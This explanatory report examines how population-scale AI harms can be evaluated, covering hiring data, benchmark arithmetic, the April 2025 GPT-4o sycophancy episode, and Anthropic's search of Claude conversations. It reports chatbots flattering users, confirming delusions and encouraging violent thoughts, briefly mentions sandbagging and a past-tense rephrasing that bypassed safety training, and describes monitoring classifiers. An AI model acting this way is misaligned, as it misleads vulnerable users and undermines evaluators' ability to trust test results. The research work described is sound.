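# Can population-scale harms be evaluated in individual AI models?

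## What it means to evaluate a population-scale harm

A population-scale harm is small or hard to see in any one case but adds up or spreads until it matters to a whole population. General-purpose AI, which can write, code, translate and answer questions, has raised fears of several such harms, including lost jobs, less reliable public knowledge and the concentration of power in fewer hands. Most safety tests examine one model at a time, and it is unclear how far they can find these harms, predict them or trace them to a particular model.

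Hiring shows the difficulty of evaluating a population-scale harm. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analyzed payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI (those whose tasks AI could do or is already doing), while employment of experienced workers held steady. The gap stood at about 19% after the paper's August 2026 revision, according to Quasa's *AI’s 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026), and the economists describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it.

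Even if AI explains part of the gap, it would be hard to say which model caused it. An employer who decides against hiring a junior programmer may have tried four chatbots that year, or may have tried none and only read that competitors were getting by with fewer people. Economists also disagree about whether there is much to explain. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026. This finding and the gap could both be real, since a graduate who misses out on a programming job may take a job in a less exposed occupation.

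### Models, systems and ways to measure harm

A model is the trained network, apart from any product that contains it. An AI system is the model as people use it, together with its interface, instructions, tools and safeguards. The same model can run in a bare chat window or in a tutoring app whose instructions forbid it to give pupils the answers, and they may learn much more from one than from the other.

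Researchers have four main ways to look for harm. Model-level evaluation tests a single model, using methods that range from question sets to experiments in which people use it. Deployment monitoring measures what happens in the real use of a released model, usually from the provider's logs. Incident databases publicly collect reports of events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Ecological measurement studies the affected population or environment rather than the model, using data such as payrolls or published texts.

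In the hiring case, a question set could show how much of a junior accountant's work a model can do, and logs could show how often people give it that work. An incident database might include a news story about a firm that replaced its trainees. Only payrolls measure the harm directly, by showing how many trainees have jobs, but unlike the other sources, they contain no information about any model.

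It helps to keep three questions apart:

1. Does this model have a harmful trait?
2. How much harm does its use do?
3. What share of an observed change is due to it?

The harm a model does depends on how many people use it as well as on its traits. A tendency to flatter users does no harm if the model has none, and even a very slight fault may do a lot of harm across half a billion users. AI could also cause a steep fall in junior hiring even if each model's marginal contribution (the harm that would disappear if its provider withdrew it and everything else adjusted) were very small. This is because employers would switch to a rival model, which is known as substitution.

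The term "systemic risk" can cause confusion because it has more than one meaning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from over 30 countries, uses it for risks that arise from how AI changes behavior, organizations and society, rather than directly from what AI can do. EU law uses it for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

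### The arithmetic of harm

The simplest way to connect a model's traits to the harm it does is a formula:

harm = (uses × rate of harmful outcomes × severity) + shared effects

The number of uses depends on a model's reach, meaning how many people use it and how often. Shared effects are those that depend on everyone's total use of all models.

In a hypothetical example of the first part, Model A has 100 million conversations a month, and one in 10,000 ends badly, at an average cost to the user of $50. That makes 10,000 bad outcomes and $500,000 of harm a month. Model B's failure rate is ten times as high, at one conversation in 1,000, with the same average cost. But it has only a million conversations a month, so its harm is $50,000. Ranking the models by failure rate would make Model B look worse, although Model A does ten times as much total harm.

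Some population-scale harms depend on the combined output of several models. Suppose employers stop reading cover letters once AI writes more than half of them. Model A writes 35% of all letters and model B writes 25%, so they pass the threshold together but not alone. Applicants who write their own letters then lose a way to stand out, even though a tester could read thousands of letters from either model and find no fault.

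Testing one model provides little of the information needed to evaluate a population-scale harm. It doesn't measure the number of uses or the shared effects, and severity has to come from outside sources such as medical scales or court awards. Testing also only partly measures the rate of harmful outcomes. That rate is the share of conversations that touch on something risky, multiplied by how often the model then responds badly, multiplied by how often a bad response leads to harm. A question set measures the second factor. Experiments with human participants can help estimate the third, at least in a laboratory, but the data for the first are in the provider's logs.

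In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests with a scoring rule, and found these terms widely missing. The main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate in 79% of the benchmarks, and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. As a partial remedy, they propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use.

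Their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, show why this matters. It refused 97.8% of requests in the self-harm category and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so its failure rate on sexual content was about seven times as high. But sexual requests were also more than a hundred times as common in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The test captures the sevenfold difference and misses the larger one. (The method is crude, since it treats every answer as a failure. A good answer to someone who mentions self-harm may well be better than a refusal.)

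In another exercise, Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright failures by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform in a year. The benchmark supplied only the model's failure rate, 0.6%. They had to find four other numbers elsewhere: about 1% of queries try to get around a model's safeguards, about 0.2% of infringements end in litigation, the platform handles about 3.6 million queries a year, and a typical award is around $31,600. Multiplying the five gives roughly $10,000. They present this as a back-of-the-envelope figure, but it shows how much the answer depends on factors outside the model.

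Two models with the same test result can differ greatly in the harm they do if one is used much more than the other. Yu and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a good response 12.5% of the time. Yet the researchers put the potential burden of harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from Anthropic's, because they estimated OpenAI's share of use at 59% and Anthropic's at 3%. They did not count injured teenagers. Their estimate rests on an assumed number of conversations per month, and on an AI grader that agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items.

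### Counterfactuals and the ecological fallacy

The formula estimates how much harm a model's use does. To say what share of an observed change is due to the model, a researcher needs a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the model or without AI as a whole. The payroll research uses occupations less exposed to AI as a rough stand-in for a world without AI, but no occupation can stand in for a world that lacks only one model.

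Inferring a single model's effects from group data is an example of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring facts about individuals, whether people, firms or models, from facts about their group. Suppose ten accounting firms have 100 junior staff each, and eight use model A while two use model B. Over a year, junior employment across the ten falls from 1,000 to 900. It would be a mistake to conclude that A caused most of the fall because most of the firms use it. The total would be the same if the eight firms with A had kept all their juniors and the two with B had let 50 go each, or if all ten had lost clients to a recession and AI had played no part.

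Brynjolfsson and colleagues have payroll records for individual workers, which are far better than industry totals, but they measure AI exposure by occupation. A worker in a highly exposed occupation may have an employer that uses no AI, and the measure doesn't distinguish one company's model from another's. Their data can provide evidence on whether AI as a whole is affecting young workers. Attributing harm to a particular model would require different data, such as records of which firms adopted which model and when.

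### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a framework for where to look for harms, with three layers that each add context. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. The human interaction layer covers who uses the system, what they want and whether they come to rely on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers the society, economy and natural environment around the system.

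They illustrate the layers with misinformation. A capability test can show how often a system produces false statements. Whether those statements deceive anyone depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether the product labels its content as synthetic, so researchers have to study people using the system. Whether public knowledge suffers also depends on factors such as norms about sharing information and the presence of trusted institutions that check facts, so the same system could affect two countries quite differently.

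Weidinger and colleagues also argue for looking beyond individual users because some effects are too small to detect in single interactions and become noticeable only across a whole system. Their example is that what people write and create becomes more alike. But when they surveyed the evaluations that existed up to October 2023, they found that most were at the capability layer and few at the other two.

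The layers do not correspond exactly to the three questions. Capability tests address whether a model has a harmful trait, and studies of human interaction help show how often the trait leads to harm. Weidinger and colleagues define the systemic layer as the impact of "an AI system" on its surroundings, but the labor-market research they list there concerns AI in general, so it does not show what share of a change is due to a given model. Harm tends to be easier to observe at higher layers but harder to attribute to an individual model.

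### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, safety questions cannot be asked or answered about a model alone, because safety depends heavily on where and how people deploy the model.

Their first example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The content of the attachment makes the email malicious, and the model that writes the email never receives the attachment. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is therefore to stop it from writing emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a true news story and add the misleading context afterward. They conclude that defenses against misuse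 belong mostly outside the model, such as in email scanners, and that testers should ask about marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technology.

Their essay is primarily about misuse, including misuse without malice, such as students cheating on homework. They think the argument applies less strongly to many other failures, including bias and toxicity. They note that some outputs are bad however they are used, such as sexual images of children and memorized copyrighted text. They also set aside cases where people rely too much on faulty legal or medical advice. For harms of that sort, they write, "studying models makes sense", and they cite an investigation that found high rates of wrong answers to questions about elections in most models.

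Within months, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that the essay made important points but was partly incorrect. O'Keefe argued that safety is sometimes a model property in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, while other interventions belong at the level of the system or its setting. In O'Keefe's view, choosing well takes skill and careful thought, and blanket statements that rule out one level or the other are not useful.

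The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. O'Keefe is concerned with where to put a fix. Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of fixes to the model alone, but their more basic claim is about where to find the answer to a safety question. One can accept that claim and still fix models, as they more or less do themselves. They note that a model cannot determine whether the person in a requested nude image has consented, yet they think it worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all such requests. That refusal is a change to the model, even though whether a given image would have been abusive depends on facts outside it.

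This argument is stronger for some population-scale harms and weaker for others. A fall in junior hiring involves no misuse. A phishing email at least comes with a malicious attachment that somebody could in principle inspect, but a manager who drafts a budget with a chatbot is hiding nothing, and any harm comes from how many other managers do the same. In such cases, a tester can learn even less from the model than in Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. But a tendency to misinform voters appears in the model's own answers, where a tester can count instances of it. So does sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

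### The evaluation gap

Even where a model's own behavior is the right thing to study, tests can mislead. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. One reason for the gap is that many benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to. A multiple-choice format may let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. In some experiments, models have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

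A sound score may also fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable originals. Testers also can't anticipate every way a request might be phrased. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

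Better tests could narrow much of this gap. Once someone suspects that warmth makes a model less accurate, it is not hard to write questions that check for this. Effects on jobs are harder to test for because they also depend on the economy. Bengio and colleagues warn that even benchmarks built from real work tasks may not reliably predict effects on employment or wages, although they give some indication of which occupations AI is most likely to affect. If a model makes accountants faster, for example, a firm can take on more clients and perhaps more accountants, or it can serve the same clients with fewer accountants. Which happens depends largely on how much more accounting people want to buy.

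## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is much easier to test for than an effect on jobs. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Late on April 27, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

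OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Some responses were merely silly, as when ChatGPT told a user who jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. But OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### How the update became sycophantic

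After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer shapes its behavior in a stage called post-training. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The model's resulting behavior depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

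The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

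A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer has the higher total, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer has the higher total, 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model toward flattery.

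Part of the problem lay outside the model, in its system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported on a comparison of the prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier one contained instructions to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and match the user's "vibe", while the later one called for warmth and honesty and ruled out flattery. OpenAI expected the new prompt to undo much of the damage quickly, but the company still replaced the model.

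### Why the checks missed it

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are question sets run without real users, on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with malicious users. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, pointed out that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

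OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their reactions with those of everyone else. Users preferred the responses of the version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But an A/B test that measures approval can't reveal a fault that users like. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, covered in the next section, found a similar pattern. The test was also less independent than it seemed, because thumbs-up data had helped train the model.

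Human testers came closest to catching the problem. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its members set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. But sycophancy was not on OpenAI's list for hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on good metrics over a few people's impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

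This update is a strong case for model-level evaluation. A few people noticed the fault before release just by talking to the model, and a suitable question set could have measured it. OpenAI hadn't included one in its launch process.

### How researchers test for sycophancy

The simplest tests check whether a model gives up a correct answer to please the user. A tester asks a factual question, then disagrees with the reply or states a mistaken opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarizes two such studies. In one, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. In the other, stating a mistaken belief led models to agree with the user 63.7% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families, a wide enough spread for testers to rank models.

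Much of the advice people ask for has no correct answer to check against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) therefore measured how often a model endorses what the user did or plans to do. The 11 models tested, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. This set contained 2,000 posts in which the community had ruled against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In response to statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

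Reddit's verdict is a rough standard because its users hear only one side of the dispute. The percentages also leave out responses that neither endorse the action nor decline to. For the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts got a response that counted, so the 47% is based on about a fifth of those statements.

The user's mood also affects how models respond. *Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions* (2026) tested six commercial models on users about to make a premature decision. Its score for how strongly the models endorsed the decision rose from 18.6 when the user sounded neutral to 31.5 when the user sounded distressed. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it rose from 8.0 to 21.2. Testing that model only with neutral prompts would make it look much safer for distressed users than it is.

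### What sycophancy does to users

Researchers need human participants to learn how often sycophantic answers lead to harm. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a nonsycophantic model. After eight turns, those who had talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends.

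The effects were larger when participants only imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply to it. In all three experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI, rather than from a person, did not significantly change how much sycophancy affected their judgment. The sycophantic model in the live conversations endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so its level of sycophancy was realistic. The researchers measured what people said they would do but did not check whether they apologized.

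*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, found smaller effects. It randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ significantly in intellectual humility.

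Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment on conflicts, with 1,099 people. Participants did not blame the other person more after a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. This seems at odds with the results of Cheng and colleagues. One possible reason is that the flattering replies in the imagined quarrels were compared with replies that sided against the participant, whereas the neutral chatbot took no side.

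Sycophancy may also reinforce political views. In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots left participants with more extreme views and more certainty about them (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025).

Experiments like these show the effect of sycophancy, because participants are otherwise treated alike. They don't show how much harm a given model does, which also depends on how sycophantic it is and on who uses it and for what. Making one model less sycophantic also might not protect its users, because some might switch to a more sycophantic rival. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

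### Models of delusional spiraling

The most serious fear about sycophancy is that it can draw people into delusions. Researchers call it "delusional spiraling" when long conversations with a chatbot leave someone dangerously confident of an outlandish belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this could happen even to a perfectly rational person by simulating a Bayesian user, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

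The user is undecided about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe will say so seven times in ten.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
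3. The chatbot replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. The user assumes that the reply was impartial and updates.

Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, the user must reach odds of 99 to 1, which takes 12 more replies supporting it than opposing it, since 1.5 to the 12th power is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, that happens in less than 1% of conversations, because the evidence leans toward the truth. With a sycophantic one, a few replies that happen to support the falsehood make the user more likely to voice it, which brings more support for it. If every reply is sycophantic, half of all users end up convinced of the falsehood.

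Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users spiraled than with an impartial chatbot. Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced this effect but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still select true facts that suited the user. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but warned users were harmed more by selected facts than by invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect.

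The simulation assumes that the chatbot is the user's only source of evidence. A real person might ask a doctor or a friend, or lose interest. Few people start out thinking it 50% likely that they live in a simulated universe, and Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rates of delusion. They argue that if ideal reasoners are vulnerable, real people probably are too. That seems right for people who rely on a chatbot for their evidence, but others may be better protected than the simulated user. The simulation shows how sycophancy could cause delusions, but its percentages don't estimate how many users become deluded.

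Batista and Griffiths get a related result from a simpler model, in which the chatbot generates its examples from whatever hypothesis the user proposes. They prove that such examples make each user more confident but, averaged over many users, bring them no closer to the truth. If everyone starts out 60% sure of theory A and 40% sure of theory B, then after enough conversation about 60% of them will be nearly certain of A and the rest nearly certain of B, whichever theory is true.

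They then tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied further examples. With the chatbot's default behavior, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. With random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. The puzzle took about five minutes and had low stakes, so it is weak evidence about beliefs that people care about, but it does show that an ordinary model can mislead people without telling them anything false.

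### Looking for harm in the population

There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number could be higher, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. But some of the 38 might have become just as ill without a chatbot, which would make the true number lower.

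The records also don't reliably show when the harm occurred. Mentions of harmful chatbot use rose over time, but Østergaard thinks part of the rise reflects greater awareness among staff. The search covered notes up to June 2025, including several weeks after the GPT-4o update, but did not distinguish between versions of ChatGPT. *The Parallel Consultation*, a wider review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that it cannot establish whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

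Chat logs at least record what the chatbot said. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

GPT-4o accounted for 81.0% of the chats and its successor, GPT-5, for 11.8%. Greater use alone could explain this gap, even if GPT-4o was no more dangerous than GPT-5. GPT-4o was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), and Moore and colleagues stopped recruiting about five months after GPT-5 replaced it. They could not identify the model that nine of the participants had used, and they had too little data to say whether the two models differed.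 They also found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 chats. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

OpenAI has data on a far larger group. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, it analyzed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put that at about 560,000 people. But many of them would have had such symptoms anyway, and OpenAI has no comparable figure for April, when it was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

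### Before and after GPT-4o

Researchers would struggle to use the rollback as a natural experiment, comparing users' health before, during and after the update. The update was fully in place for only about three days, and nearly everyone received it at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. The version that OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was also a poor baseline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and he and other leaders had begun receiving puzzling emails from people enthralled by ChatGPT in March, a month before the update.

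GPT-4o's later removal was a more abrupt change. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, brought it back after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares reactions to the August switch across cultures. One person wrote in Japanese about crying all morning, and another wrote in English that the change felt like losing a companion. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) tracked daily mood and topics in a Reddit community for people with AI partners, looking for a jump or a change of trend after August 7. Both papers measure how people reacted to losing the model, which doesn't show whether it had been making them ill, since someone may grieve for a chatbot that was harming them.

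*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compares the psychological safety of successive GPT models. Such comparisons can show differences in a trait, but outsiders can't make them for every version. As of August 2026, the latest fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered dated from November 2024, five months before the update.

The best chance to measure the update's harm was OpenAI's A/B test before launch. Comparing signs of distress among users of the old and new versions could have shown what difference the new one made. The test would have had to be large, because at a rate of 0.07%, a group of 10,000 people would include about seven with signs of psychosis or mania, too few to reveal a modest increase. OpenAI compared the groups on approval and use instead. As a result, although it could trace the flattery to one version within days, nobody knows how many people that version harmed. That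 number also matters for the lawsuits now facing the company.

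## Measuring harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations

OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress when it released the April update. Anthropic has since run a broad search of this kind on conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to search about 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, for cases in which Claude might have distorted what people believed, valued or did.

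About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of the rest were with two other Claude models. The results therefore describe a mixture of models as people used them in one week. Sharma and colleagues leave comparisons between models to future work.

### Potential and actualized harm

The paper defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions.

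The paper's example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which is reality distortion. It could pressure someone who cares about wildlife into putting economic needs first, which is value judgment distortion. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates the person's position, which is action distortion. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

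Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measure disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation creates. They compare it to the potential for harm that exists when a doctor controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, even if the doctor never abuses that power. They rate potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild potential for reality distortion, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

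The paper calls disempowerment "actualized" when the conversation contains signs that it happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude drafted. This is stronger evidence of harm, but it still comes only from what the user typed.

### How the monitoring works

The method builds on *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in conversations without having people read them. It has four stages:

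1. **Screening.** Claude Haiku 4.5, a lightweight model, discards conversations with little bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical ones. It also discards those in which the user has malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total.
2. **Classification.** Claude Opus 4.5 rates each remaining conversation for the three kinds of potential. It also rates four "amplifying factors" that may make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. If the potential is moderate or severe, Opus 4.5 also looks for signs that it was actualized.
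3. **Summaries.** Opus 4.5 describes what the user and the AI did in each flagged conversation.
4. **Clustering.** Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarizes each group for the researchers to read.

Clio's developers acknowledge that identifying details could get past its safeguards and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, challenges those safeguards. Anthropic also uses this kind of analysis to track what work people use Claude for, which is relevant to the later section on entry-level jobs.

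### What the search found

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and signs of actualized action distortion in 0.018%. They detected no actualized distortion of value judgments.

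The rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Reality distortion most often occurred through sycophancy, when a user proposed a theory and Claude endorsed it. Claude rarely invented facts to mislead people. Some users described ordinary events as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In most conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the problem grew as the conversation went on, much like the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated. In one group of about 50 conversations with signs that harm had occurred, people had sent others, often partners or relatives, messages that Claude had drafted or coached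 them to write. Many regretted sending them, and some said the words didn't sound like their own.

The reliability of these rates depends on the classifiers. To check them, a human labeler rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a loose standard, because moderate and severe are only one level apart.

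False alarms matter a lot when real cases are so rare. A rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated one in 200 of the conversations that passed screening as severe, it would have produced about 550 false alarms, nearly half that number. A check on 50 conversations is too small to rule out such an error rate. In a separate check, the screening stage missed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

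The researchers think the rates of actualized harm are probably lower bounds, since someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell Claude. This is plausible, but it assumes that false alarms don't outnumber missed cases. They had only a handful of examples to refine the classifiers for actualized harm. They had none for value judgments, so detecting no cases in that category is weak evidence that there weren't any.

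### From rates to numbers of people

To convey the scale, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, 76,000 of those would involve severe potential for reality distortion. They call 100 million a conservative assumption because ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users.

The calculation also assumes that Claude's rate holds for other companies' models and users, but Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between providers. Even for the same model, the rate could change a lot with the mix of topics. Suppose a model shows moderate or severe potential in 8% of conversations about relationships and 0.5% of all others. If 5% of its conversations are about relationships, the overall rate is about 0.9%. If 20% are, the rate is 2%.

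The 76,000 figure also counts conversations rather than people, and one person with a persistent delusion may account for many of them. These conversations are risky but aren't confirmed cases of harm. The same calculation with the rate for actualized reality distortion gives 48,000 conversations a day.

### Users' approval

Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 80% of all ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment, and for those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average for conversations with actualized action distortion, where users often expressed regret.

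This fits what happened with GPT-4o, whose users preferred the flattering version in OpenAI's tests. To see whether Anthropic's training might have a similar effect, Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the replies that the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model was therefore less of a problem than raw user approval would be, but it did little to prevent disempowering replies.

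### The rise after May 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used the rated conversations to look for trends. They sampled about 43,000 a month from October 2024 to October 2025, plus part of November. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the period and rose sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May.

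The researchers say their data do not support attributing the rise to any model version. The rise took place over several months, whereas a new model alone might be expected to cause a jump at its release. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of Claude. If so, its apparent consequences became more common in the data despite that decline.

There are several other possible explanations:

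- **People discussed different topics.** High-risk topics made up a growing share of the rated conversations. But the rate also rose within those topics, so this can't be the whole explanation.
- **Users changed, or became more open.** Signs of vulnerability increased substantially. More vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations, or the same people may have become more comfortable talking about their troubles.
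- **People had fewer other complaints.** As models made fewer basic mistakes, users had less reason to report bad code, so personal conversations could make up more of the ratings even if they were no more common.

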